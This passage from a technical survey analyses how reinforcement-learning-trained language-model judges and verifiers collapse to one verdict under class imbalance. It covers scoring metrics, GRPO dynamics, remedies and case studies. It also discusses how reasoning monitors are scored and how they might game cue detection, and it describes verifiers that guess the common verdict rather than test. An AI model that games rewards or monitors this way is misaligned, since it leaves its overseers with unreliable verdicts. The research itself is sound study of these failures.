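π × (1 − π)² + (1 − π) × π² = π(1 − π)

At a base rate of 1%, the constant answer receives an average penalty of 0.0099 per case. A perfect judge receives no penalty, so even perfect skill improves the score by less than 0.01 per case. A judge using the earlier detector would state 13.9% after an alarm and 0.2% otherwise, and its average penalty would be 0.0089, only 0.001 lower than the constant answer's. If half the cases contained an event, the constant answer's penalty would be 0.25 and the same detector would reduce it by 0.144, about 140 times as much.

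The better policy still gets a higher reward, and an ideal learner would find it, but a gain of 0.001 is easily lost among other influences on the reward. With a length penalty of 0.002 for writing out its reasoning, the judge would get a higher reward by stating 1% without reading anything. The logarithmic score, another proper score, shrinks less as events become rarer but has the same problem. The average loss from stating the base rate is 0.69 when half the cases contain an event and 0.056 when 1% do.

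Dividing by the constant policy's penalty makes the results easier to read. The detector's penalty is about 10% lower than the constant policy's 0.0099, so it has a skill of 0.10 on a scale where always answering the base rate scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Multiplying the penalty by a weight w whenever the event occurs makes a proper score improper. A judge that believes the probability is p then does best by stating wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p). If w is 99 and p is 1%, its best answer is 50%. Lerch and colleagues give the general form of this result. The extreme is to score only the cases where the event occurred, which makes the best answer always 100%. A heavier weight on events therefore rewards exaggerated probabilities, though for verdicts it can express a real difference in how much harm each kind of error does.

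A score can emphasize extremes and still be proper. For a quantity such as rainfall, a forecaster can state the probability of exceeding each possible amount, and the score can give more weight to errors at high amounts in every case, wet or dry. With this weighting, the simulated extremist ranked last again. But a yes-or-no event has only one threshold, so the weighting just multiplies the Brier score by a constant. Even for continuous quantities, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at distinguishing good forecasts from bad.

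### Ranking cases without a cut-off

Some metrics ignore verdicts and measure how well a judge's suspicion scores rank the cases. Lowering the cut-off for flagging tends to raise both recall and the false alarm rate, and the ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate across cut-offs. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is also known as average precision. A judge that gives every case the same score has an ROC area of 0.5 and an average precision equal to the base rate.

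*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows that class imbalance can lower average precision without changing the ROC area. The ROC area was 0.934 both for a set of 100 events and 100 non-events and for a set with the same events and 1,900 non-events, while average precision fell from 0.918 to 0.463. At one cut-off, 94% of flagged cases were events in the balanced set, compared with fewer than 48% in the imbalanced set.

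Many researchers conclude that the precision-recall area is the better metric for rare events. The usual reason, given in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that a low false alarm rate can still mean many false alarms. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim and found that authors often made it without a citation or cited works that do not argue for it.

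Their own argument starts from a formula for each area. The ROC area is one minus the average false alarm rate when the cut-off is set at the score of each real event in turn. The precision-recall area uses the same rates but divides each by the share of all cases above the cut-off, so mistakes near the top of the list count for much more. If a judge has ranked a non-event just above an event, swapping the two adds the same amount to the ROC area wherever they are in the list, but adds more to the precision-recall area the higher they are. This holds at any base rate. They argue that the choice between the two areas should depend on how people will use the scores.

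They also found that choosing by precision-recall area can be unfair to groups with lower event rates. In simulations with two groups, whose event rates were 5% and 1%, choosing among random reorderings by this metric improved the ranking in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. For a content filter, the groups might be two languages. On real data, the pattern was clear only where the groups' event rates differed widely.

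McDermott and colleagues are right that class imbalance alone is not a reason to prefer the precision-recall area to the ROC area. But the precision-recall area does suit a common situation, in which reviewers can check only the most suspicious cases and care how many of them are real. If every missed event matters equally, the ROC area is the better guide.

Neither area reliably detects a collapse to a constant answer. For example, a judge that gives every flawed solution a 30% chance of being flawed and every sound one a 1% chance ranks them perfectly, so both areas are 1. But if the judge flags only solutions it rates above 50%, it never flags any.

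### What language-model benchmarks chose

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A model must name the earliest wrong step or answer that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. The paper uses this mean to balance excessive criticism against failure to find errors, and calls it an F1 score, although the calculation does not use precision.

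The difference matters because the classes are uneven. The team had selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but its experts found errors in many that reached the right answer, including 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, the hardest source. That left Omni-MATH with 759 flawed solutions and 241 sound ones. A judge that called every Omni-MATH solution flawed would have an ordinary F1 of 0.86 for detecting errors but would score 0 under the benchmark's rule.

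Having to name the step also removes most of the credit for guessing. A judge that flagged half the solutions at random and guessed one of eight steps for each would score about 0.11, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss that didn't have to name the step. But a judge that recognized every flawed solution and always named the wrong step would score 0, so a low score does not by itself indicate a constant verdict.

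In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the Matthews correlation to score how well models judge whether a solution is correct. They had noticed that many models gave nearly the same verdict every time. WizardMath-7B, for example, accepted 99.3% of the correct solutions and rejected only 0.5% of the flawed ones. Its Matthews correlation was 0, whereas its F1 for "correct" would have been about 0.64. Zeng and colleagues preferred the Matthews correlation to balanced accuracy because it gives such models 0 instead of 0.5. The Peirce score, which is a rescaled balanced accuracy, would also have given them 0.

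A judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time can get a higher Matthews correlation than Peirce score. Claude 3 Haiku, when its prompt included three worked examples, accepted 99.0% of correct solutions and rejected 8.1% of flawed ones. Its Peirce score was 0.07 and its Matthews correlation was 0.17, because the ratio of the second to the first grows as the verdicts become more one-sided. Zeng and colleagues also count negative correlations as 0, so a judge can score 0 without giving a constant answer. MetaMath-70B scored 0 after judging only 7.8% of correct solutions and 0.3% of flawed ones correctly, mainly because it could not follow the instructions.

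OpenAI's 2025 work on monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, uses the squared geometric mean. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes this as recall times specificity, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0, and one that guesses at random averages at most 0.25.

A monitor can also give a constant answer within one part of an experiment. In some of these tests, researchers insert a cue that points to a particular answer, and the monitor must decide from the reasoning whether the cue influenced the model. A monitor could flag every response whose prompt contains the cue and no others. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) guards against this by calculating specificity separately for prompts without the cue and for prompts with the cue where the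 model did not give the suggested answer. It multiplies recall by the geometric mean of the two specificities. That monitor has a specificity of 100% on the first kind of prompt and 0% on the second, so its score is 0.

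## How reinforcement learning settles on one verdict

A judge reaches a constant answer through many small updates, and these can take it there even when it could have learned to do better. The simplest example is a judge that ignores its input and flags with probability q. One adjustable number, the bias b, sets that probability:

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b))

A bias of zero gives a coin toss, and a large negative bias gives almost permanent silence.

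### The pull towards the common verdict

Under an accuracy reward this judge earns, on average, πq + (1 − π)(1 − q). Training moves the bias in whichever direction raises that figure, at a speed proportional to the slope, or gradient. A small rise in q changes the reward by 2π − 1 times as much, and a small rise in b changes q by q(1 − q) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

gradient on the bias = q(1 − q)(2π − 1)

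The last factor is negative whenever events make up less than half the cases, so training pushes the judge towards never flagging an event. In *RL Tango*, where most early solutions were wrong, the factor was positive, and the verifier ended up flagging every solution. The factor q(1 − q) is largest at q = 1/2 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. The judge therefore changes quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches a single verdict, but the direction of change does not reverse.

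Now give the judge some evidence, in the form of a number x that averages δ on events and 0 on other cases. The judge uses b + wx in place of b, with the weight w starting at zero. The event-free cases then contribute nothing to the gradient on the weight, and the events contribute in proportion to their share:

gradient on the weight = q(1 − q)πδ

If π is 5% and δ is 1, the pull on the bias is 0.9 × q(1 − q) and the pull on the weight is 0.05 × q(1 − q), so the pull towards a constant answer is 18 times as strong as the pull towards judging. The ratio depends on how the evidence is coded, and falls to about 9.5 if x is shifted to average zero over all cases.

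This head start for the bias can keep a judge from learning to use even a perfect clue. Suppose that x is always 1 on events and 0 otherwise, so a judge relying on it could be right every time. A judge that starts by flagging half of all cases at random and follows the exact gradient at first flags events less and less often, because the falling bias outweighs the growing weight. Its flag rate on events drops below one in 250,000 before it starts to recover. An algorithm that learns from sampled verdicts would have stopped sampling flags long before that. The flag rate on events rises from the start only if δ² is greater than 18, or δ is above about 4.2. A pretrained language model usually has some ability to recognize errors, so its weight does not start at zero and its prospects are better.

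Ordinary supervised training also begins with a constant answer, but the network usually later learns to use the input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, showed that networks first learn to match the overall label frequencies while ignoring the input. People trained on the same task over three days did much the same. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) found that performance on the rare class gets worse at first, and the network learns this class only once the gradient from the common class is small. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) describes the same sequence.

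Under the usual supervised loss, the logarithmic score, a judge that always states the base rate continues to learn from the evidence. The gradient on the bias, π − q, is zero at that point, but the gradient on the weight is still π(1 − π)δ. Under an accuracy reward, the constant answer is a verdict rather than a frequency, and both gradients shrink toward zero as the judge approaches it.

### What a group of eight contributes

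GRPO estimates these gradients from a few sampled verdicts on each case, and a group whose verdicts all agree contributes no gradient. The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem for groups of eight verdicts at a base rate of 5%.

| Chance of a flag, q | Gradient on the bias | Groups with both verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.225 | 99% |
| 10% | −0.081 | 57% |
| 2% | −0.018 | 15% |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | 0.8% |

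The last column assumes that q is the same for every case. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that variation between cases always increases the share of uniform groups. If the 2% came from a judge that always flagged the same one case in 50 and never flagged the others, no group would contain both verdicts. In the paper's training run on school mathematics, with groups of four, 69% of groups were uniform.

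Classifiers can have this problem before reinforcement learning begins. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers per document from a model they had already trained to classify contracts, peer reviews and hospital notes. The model gave both right and wrong answers for only 19% to 29% of the documents, depending on the data set. *StepWiser* also reports identical verdicts and zero gradients.

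Most of the mixed groups that remain push the judge toward never flagging. If 50 of 1,000 cases are events and the judge flags 2% of the time whether or not a case is an event, about 149 groups contain both verdicts, but only seven of these come from events. In the other 142, the flag is wrong, so the update makes flagging less likely.

Each of these updates is a strong one. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the advantages in terms of how many answers in the group are right and wrong:

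advantage of a right answer = √(wrong ÷ right)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(right ÷ wrong)

A lone dissenter among eight therefore gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, while the other seven get 0.38 with the opposite sign. Without the division by the standard deviation, the dissenter would get only 0.875 either way. The division triples the force of a rare flag, which would be useful if rare flags were usually right. At a base rate of 5%, an uninformed judge's flags are wrong on 95% of cases, so there are 19 strong pushes against flagging for every one in favour. (The division also cancels any extra payoff for hits, since all the answers in a group face the same label.)

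Standardization can even produce a constant answer that the reward does not favour. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and rewarded them with the logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove the answer to 1%, the lowest permitted value, in every category where the true probability was below one half, and to 99% in the others. Removing the division by the standard deviation cut the average calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002. A 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern.

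This happens because the rewards in a group vary most when the less likely outcome occurs, so dividing by that variation shrinks the penalties that would otherwise restrain overconfidence. Accuracy hardly changed, but the effect on rare events could be serious. In the earlier detector example, the stated probability should be 13.9% after an alarm and 0.2% otherwise, but a judge trained this way would probably ignore the alarm and output 1% in both cases.

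### Rewards for a guess

A right verdict does not show that the judge worked anything out. Wang and colleagues divide the chance of a right answer into two parts:

chance of being right = r + (1 − r) × g

Here r is the chance that the model reasons its way to the answer, and g is the chance that it is right when it does not. For a mathematics problem with an open answer, g is close to zero, but with k options it is about 1/k, or one half for a yes-or-no verdict. GRPO gives a lucky correct answer the same advantage as a reasoned one in the same group. Wang and colleagues call the part of the training signal that comes from luck the "spurious advantage".

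A judge that reasons successfully in 20% of attempts and tosses a coin in the rest is right 60% of the time, but only a third of its right verdicts come from reasoning. Class imbalance makes this worse, because guessing the common verdict succeeds far more often than a coin toss. If 5% of cases have a problem and the judge answers "nothing wrong" in the other 80% of attempts, it is right 96% of the time, and only about a fifth of its right verdicts come from reasoning. Training then mostly reinforces text that had no bearing on the rewarded verdict.

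Wang and colleagues give two possible examples of this. In one, a small model trained with GRPO correctly worked out that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107, but then chose the letter for a different option. They suggest the model had learned a shortcut for picking letters that did not depend on its working. Two chosen examples cannot establish that, but GRPO's results were also about three times as unstable between checkpoints on multiple-choice tests as on open-answer ones.

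Their correction, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same advantage, c, and every wrong answer −c × (number right ÷ number wrong), so the advantages still sum to zero. On a model with half a billion parameters, it raised accuracy from 65.6% to 71.9% on SAT mathematics questions and from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions. Accuracy on MATH-500, which has open answers, fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The SAT gain may amount to only four questions, since all the reported SAT scores are multiples of 1/64. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, did as well on the SAT questions and slightly better on AQuA in the same comparison.

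SignBalance was not designed for lopsided verdicts, and its formula suggests that it would make them worse. If only one of eight answers flags the event, that answer would get +c if it is right but −7c if it is wrong, because the other seven would then be right. GRPO gives the right and wrong flags weights of equal size. At a base rate of 5%, the total push against lone flags would be 133 times the push in favour under SignBalance, compared with 19 times under GRPO.

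### Why a policy stays where it is

Once a judge has almost stopped flagging, training barely pushes it to flag less, but the reward plateau described earlier keeps it from drifting back. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), another version of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, derives this plateau from the basic algorithm. Each update is the reward, 1 or 0, multiplied by the direction that would make the sampled answer more likely. If the chance of a right answer is p, the update is zero with probability 1 − p and a sudden jump otherwise, so when p is zero, every update is zero.

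Their result concerns a single question, but it also applies to each case a judge sees. A silent judge is on a reward plateau at 0 for every event and at 1 for every event-free case, where it has nothing to gain by changing. At a base rate of 5%, its average reward is therefore flat at 0.95, and training gives it no signal toward the extra 0.05 that a perfect judge would earn.

In practice a model's probabilities never reach zero, so the plateau has a slight slope. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, show that this helps little because the internal score of each possible answer changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. A better answer that the model almost never gives therefore becomes more likely very slowly, even when the update uses the exact gradient. Sampling slows learning further, because hardly any groups on real events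 then contain a flag.

A third option can strengthen the trap. In one of Mei and Osband's examples, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the worst answer lowers the average reward so much that the second-best looks good by comparison, and training takes more than 7,000 steps to escape. A judge with only two verdicts does not have this problem, but it could arise if an unreadable response receives a lower reward than a wrong verdict.

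A fixed reference can restore a training signal to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Nie and colleagues use one in place of the group average, so that every right answer gets +1 and every wrong one gets −1. With groups of four, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 28.4% to 73.8%. The change helps a solver because a group of wrong answers now discourages it from repeating them. A judge that never reports an event would also be discouraged from repeating its answer, but only on the 5% of cases with an event. On the other 95%, the new signal would reinforce that answer.

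Li and Ng reward the reasoning as well as the answer, by checking each sentence against evidence. Two responses with the same wrong answer can then earn different rewards, which gives the model a gradient to follow. This method needs a checker that can tell good reasoning from bad.

### What can free a policy

Most other remedies make rare verdicts more frequent during training. The most direct is a higher sampling temperature, which flattens the model's answer probabilities. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so the probability of a flag rises from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to 12.5% (1 to 7). The share of groups of eight answers that contain both verdicts rises from 15% to 66%. But if the judge still cannot tell events from other cases, 95% of the additional flags are wrong, and the updates make flagging less likely again. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement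 Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that a higher temperature "merely postpones, rather than averts" the loss of variety.

Looser clipping lets a rare answer recover faster. With its normal clipping, GRPO stops encouraging an answer within a round of updates once its probability has risen by 20%. *DAPO* points out that this limits an answer at 1% to about 1.2%, while an answer at 90% can rise freely. It raises the limit to 28%, so a flag that starts at 2% would need about 14 successful rounds to reach 50%, rather than 18.

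In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that standard clipping narrows a model's choices even when the rewards are random. Clipping's upper limit reduces entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread, more than its lower limit increases it. A judge could therefore drift towards whichever verdict it already favoured, even if the labels were balanced.

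Removing the upper limit raised the share of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, but raised its average accuracy only from 38.0% to 38.2%. Average accuracy is the relevant measure for a judge, because a coin toss will almost always produce the right verdict at least once in 32 attempts. Entropy still fell when Park and colleagues trained with true rewards and no upper limit.

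An entropy bonus pays the model directly for staying undecided. If β is the size of the bonus and p is the probability of an event given what the judge can make of the case, the best policy under an accuracy reward satisfies

log-odds of a flag = (2p − 1) ÷ β

With β at 0.3, this gives the following flag rates:

| What the judge can tell | p | Best chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly an event | 100% | 97% |
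| The earlier detector's alarm | 13.9% | 8% |
| Only a base rate of 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Certainly not an event | 0% | 3% |

The bonus can keep a judge with a perfect clue from settling on one verdict, because the judge continues to flag often enough to learn to use the clue. It does little for a judge with weak evidence, because a flag is still the likelier verdict only when p is above 50%, whatever the size of the bonus. The bonus also causes mistakes, such as flagging 3% of the cases that the judge's evidence shows to be harmless.

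A language model can also earn the bonus by rewording its reasoning while giving the same verdict. *PAEC* (2026) makes a related criticism of bonuses spread evenly over a whole response, and instead encourages variety at the points most likely to affect later reasoning. This improved results in mathematics, where many routes may lead to an answer. For a judge, the corresponding point might be where it decides whether a step looks suspicious.

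Mei and Osband propose changing the update so that rare answers count for more when they do better than average and less when they do worse. They prove that this escapes the trap quickly if each situation has its own parameters. They also construct a counterexample in which situations share parameters and the same action is good in some and bad in others. A judge deciding whether to flag a case is in the same position. In an image-recognition test with shared parameters, the method still recovered faster than the standard one, so such counterexamples may be rare in practice.

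None of these methods rewards a flag in a case where silence was rewarded before. For example, *DAPO*'s other main technique discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If a judge flags 2% of cases regardless of their content, mixed groups are equally common among events and non-events, so 95% of the surviving groups still come from event-free cases. Every group now carries a signal, but the combined signal still favors silence.

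Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would be readmitted. The true readmission rate was 22%, but when they discarded uniform groups and left the classes unbalanced, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586. Also balancing the classes gave 0.652, and balancing without discarding any groups gave 0.645. The model trained on unbalanced classes may have been close to maximizing its reward, since a patient's notes seldom make readmission more likely than not.

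Their contract data support that interpretation. The rarest of the three labels made up only 11% of cases, but the answer was usually clear from the text, and the model scored 0.857 without balancing and 0.851 with it.

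## Verifiers trained on lopsided labels

Four projects have reported trouble when using reinforcement learning to train a language-model verifier on data with more of one label than the other. Two of them are *RL Tango* and *StepWiser*. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Mirror-Verifier, which writes a critique of a mathematical solution and ends with "True" or "False". In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER, which decides whether a program would pass the tests of a programming contest. All four projects started from Alibaba's Qwen models, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Each project ran into class imbalance while building a verifier, rather than setting out to study it, and mentioned it to justify a design choice.

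| | *RL Tango* | *StepWiser* | Yang and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Cases | Mathematical solutions | Single steps in solutions | Mathematical solutions | Contest programs |
| Commoner label | "Incorrect", share not given | "Correct", 56.5% or 70.2% for the 1.5B model | "False", about 75% | "Unaccepted", 85% |
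| Reward | Right verdict, plus a format score | Right verdict | Right verdict | Right verdict |
| Outcome | Always "incorrect" | Too many "correct" verdicts | Drift to "False" for everything | Less testing, no gain in accuracy |
| Remedy | Larger updates on the rare class | Equal numbers of each label | Equal numbers of each label | Pay mainly for proof of a bug |

### Collapse on mostly wrong solutions

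The verifier in *RL Tango* judged each step of a solution and then the whole, but its judgments of the steps did not count towards its reward. A correct verdict on the whole added 1, and following the required format added up to 0.8. When the verifier's five sampled verdicts on a solution agree, their rewards differ only in the format score, so the update teaches the verifier to lay out its steps properly but nothing about how to judge them.

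To prevent the collapse, the project multiplied each advantage by a weight that depends on the true label:

weight ∝ 1 ÷ √(number of solutions with that label)

A running average smooths the counts of right and wrong solutions from batch to batch. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each verdict on a right solution gets three times the weight of a verdict on a wrong one, which offsets only part of the nine-to-one imbalance. The weight has to be applied to the advantage, because GRPO's standardization would cancel a larger reward.

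The finished verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, where a constant verdict scores 0, so it had not collapsed. But no experiment in the paper or its appendices isolates the effect of the weights. The ablations, on a toy task of joining the last letters of words, freeze either the solver or the verifier. Other parts of the training may have helped too. The verifier trained for 40 steps before its verdicts began to guide the solver, and the labels would have become more balanced anyway as the solver improved.

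Mirror-Verifier comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on more than 100,000 critiques, keeping only those whose verdict matched the known answer, and then applied reinforcement learning. When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the judge quickly moved towards answering "False" every time. When they sampled equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, training was fairly stable, and both the reward and F1 rose gradually. They also restricted the later training to problems that the solver got right less than 60% of the time, but do not say whether the unbalanced run used the same selection.

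This collapse happened even though the project had removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation and had trained the judge in critique. The fine-tuned judge was still weak. When the 7B version's verdicts were used to weight a vote among 16 solutions, the vote was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for a plain majority. For a judge that weak, "False" may have been close to the best answer in most cases. *CoVerRL* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which a verifier trained without balancing ended up rejecting nearly every solution.

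### A judge that became too lenient

The imbalance in *StepWiser* was in the opposite direction, towards "correct" labels, and came from the labelling method. *StepWiser* labels a step by having the solver finish the solution 16 times from that point. The simplest rule counts a step as correct if any of the 16 attempts reaches the right answer, so a flawed step passes if the solver recovers from it even once. This rule labelled 70.2% of the 1.5B model's steps "correct". Another rule divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it and labels the step correct if the ratio exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it labelled 56.5% of steps correct. A third rule adds part of the improvement in success to the success rate itself.

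The project tested the effect of balancing on the 7B model but does not report that model's label split. The ratio rule's threshold for that model was 0.7. A lower threshold labels more steps "correct" on the same data, so the split may well have been more lopsided than 56.5%. The results in the table are averages over ProcessBench's four sources of problems.

| Labelling rule | Training labels | First error found in flawed solutions | Sound solutions passed | ProcessBench score |
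|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any success | Balanced | 55% | 53% | 53.8 |
| Any success | Unbalanced | 28% | 69% | 40.0 |
| Success plus improvement | Balanced | 64% | 60% | 61.9 |
| Success plus improvement | Unbalanced | 38% | 70% | 49.4 |
| Ratio | Balanced | 59% | 63% | 60.5 |
| Ratio | Unbalanced | 36% | 73% | 47.9 |

Under every rule, the judge trained on unbalanced labels found far fewer errors and accepted more of the correct solutions. It became lenient but still found between a quarter and two fifths of the errors, so it did not settle on a constant answer. *StepWiser* reports that the bias grew during training and eventually led to instability and collapse, so the size of the drop in errors found may depend on when training stopped.

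About half of the drop under the ratio rule comes from the metric. The ProcessBench score is a harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven accuracies. It fell by 12.6 points, while the plain average of the two accuracies fell by 6.5, from about 61% to 54%. The judge still got worse overall, and lack of data does not explain this. The better judge, trained on balanced data, had fewer examples to learn from, because balancing discards 13% of them at a 56.5% split and 40% at a 70.2% split.

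The reward alone does not easily explain so large a shift. On unbalanced data, accuracy on each label counts in proportion to how common the label is, as *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also points out for models that write critiques. At a 56.5% split, accuracy on the more common label counts only 1.3 times as much, yet the share of errors found fell by more than a third. Either the 7B model's labels were much more uneven than that, or training amplified a small bias. The first rule's labels were clearly more lopsided on the 1.5B model, but its score on the 7B model fell by 13.8 points, only slightly more than the ratio rule's. Imbalance therefore seems to matter, but these results don't show that the harm grows in proportion to it.

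The project's early runs had a separate problem. The judge gave four verdicts on each step, but its choices narrowed so quickly, especially in the 7B model, that all four became identical and training stalled after about 200 steps. Raising the upper clipping limit, as in *DAPO*, produced higher rewards, and the full runs lasted 800 steps.

This stall can happen without a collapse to a constant answer. A judge can give four identical verdicts on every step while answering "correct" on some steps and "incorrect" on others. It has become certain, perhaps too early, but its verdict still depends on the step. Unlike the share of unanimous groups, recall and the false alarm rate distinguish the two conditions.

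### Larger models and program code

ARBITER extends the evidence to a larger model and another subject. It reads a problem and a program, and can write and run its own tests before giving a verdict. Deng and colleagues trained it on 20,000 programs, of which contest judges had accepted only 15%. In a diagnostic run that rewarded only the verdict, the training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45% to over 70%.

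They attribute this to the verifier guessing the common verdict, which would be right on 85% of the training programs. That is the most likely explanation, but they do not report the run's recall or false alarm rate, and they did no comparison run with balanced labels. Rewarding only verdicts might have discouraged testing somewhat even with equal numbers of sound and faulty programs.

Their remedy was to reward evidence. A correct rejection now earns 0.05 by itself, and up to 0.20 if it comes with a legal test input. An input that breaks the program earns a further 0.75, and naming the right type of failure earns the last 0.05. A correct acceptance earns 1. Rejecting everything, which used to earn 0.85 on average, would now earn about 0.17 even with a legal but harmless input each time, and accepting everything would earn 0.15. After training on this reward, ARBITER correctly judged 87.4%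 of the programs in a new benchmark, up from 71.4% before training. Two thirds of those programs were faulty, so constant rejection would have scored 66.7%.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest counterexample in *SWE-RM*. Without reinforcement learning, they trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier to predict whether a coding agent had fixed a software fault. They kept the amount of data constant and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts from 2:1 to 1:8. The table gives the results for attempts by two coding models, the second of which is stronger. Calibration error is the average gap between the verifier's stated probability and the observed frequency of success.

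| Successes : failures in training | ROC area, first coder | Calibration error, first coder | ROC area, second coder | Calibration error, second coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

The verifier ranked attempts almost as well after training on eight failures per success as it did after training on equal numbers, but its probabilities became much less accurate. Much of that error probably comes from a mismatch in base rates, because only 11% of those training attempts succeeded, while the second coding model succeeded on 67% of the test problems. A verifier trained on so few successes might score nearly every attempt below 50%, and so reject it at that cut-off, but still rank the attempts well. In that case, a lower cut-off would make its verdicts useful again without retraining.

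This fits the earlier point that a supervised loss, unlike an accuracy reward, still provides a training signal when a verifier gives the same answer every time. Clear evidence can also keep a judge trained with reinforcement learning from settling on a constant answer, as it seems to have done for Zhou and colleagues' contract classifier.

### One-sided verdicts on balanced labels

Factors other than label frequency could also cause these collapses. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small models to judge Python functions, exactly half of which contained a bug. The answer "correct" earned a fixed reward b whether or not it was true. The answer "buggy" earned r only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed. A developer could easily end up with a reward like this, because tests can prove that a function has a bug but not that it has none.

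Let p be the chance that the model's proposed input works, which was 71% to 74% before training. On a buggy function, reporting the bug earns p × r on average and answering "correct" earns b. Reporting therefore pays only if

p × r ÷ b > 1

Bottman and Oblomkov checked this prediction in seven settings, which also included logic puzzles and a task where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run that began above 1 collapsed, but in six of the settings, runs that began far enough below 1 did. The reward for bugs could also be set too high. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

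Runs that began just above 1 first moved in the wrong direction. On code, the share of buggy functions that the model reported fell almost to zero before recovering, because the correct functions were at first also pushing the model towards "correct". In the one run that trained on buggy functions alone, the share rose from the start. A quick early collapse, like the one in *RL Tango*, therefore does not prove that a verifier would have stayed collapsed.

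The logic puzzles also provide a version of the test for a trap described earlier, in which a judge that already discriminates is trained further on the reward that caused the collapse. The puzzles ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and the unchecked answer was yes. At a ratio of 0.92, a model trained on that reward from the start came to recognize only 4% to 15% of the conclusions that did not follow, and recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. A copy first trained on a reward for valid proofs alone kept recognizing at least 67% in three runs with the same payoffs.

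The first phase of training weakened the apparent trap by making the copy better at justifying this answer, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. For the improved copy, the ratio was about 1.07, so the honest verdict now earned more reward. The constant answer was therefore the best one only for the weaker model. In a related experiment on easier puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart after the model's verdicts had collapsed to a single answer, so a constant verdict does not mean that a judge has lost the ability to distinguish the cases.

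Changing the reward also changed ARBITER's verdicts. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever it accepted a faulty program. Their published rates imply that, on the benchmark's 630 harder programs, ARBITER then accepted 31 faulty programs instead of 46 but rejected 78 sound ones instead of 49. They left the penalty out of the final version.

Response length is another possible cause. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to verify mathematical proofs. Early in training the models tended to accept proofs, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections, which had to locate a flaw. Standard GRPO gives every response the same total weight, divided among its words, so each word of a short response counts for more. If an acceptance is 200 words long and a rejection 2,000, each word of the acceptance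 has ten times the weight. When short acceptances earn reward, training reinforces them disproportionately, even if the labels are balanced.

*ProofVerifier* mixes this weighting with one that treats all words in the group equally, which would reduce the factor in the same example from ten to about five. The 32B verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% with the full recipe, which also included a filter against garbled reasoning. In a project where most solutions are wrong, this length effect would work against the common verdict of "incorrect", so it cannot explain the collapses to that verdict. It could have added to *StepWiser*'s leniency if that judge's approvals were also shorter.

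### From 25% to 1%

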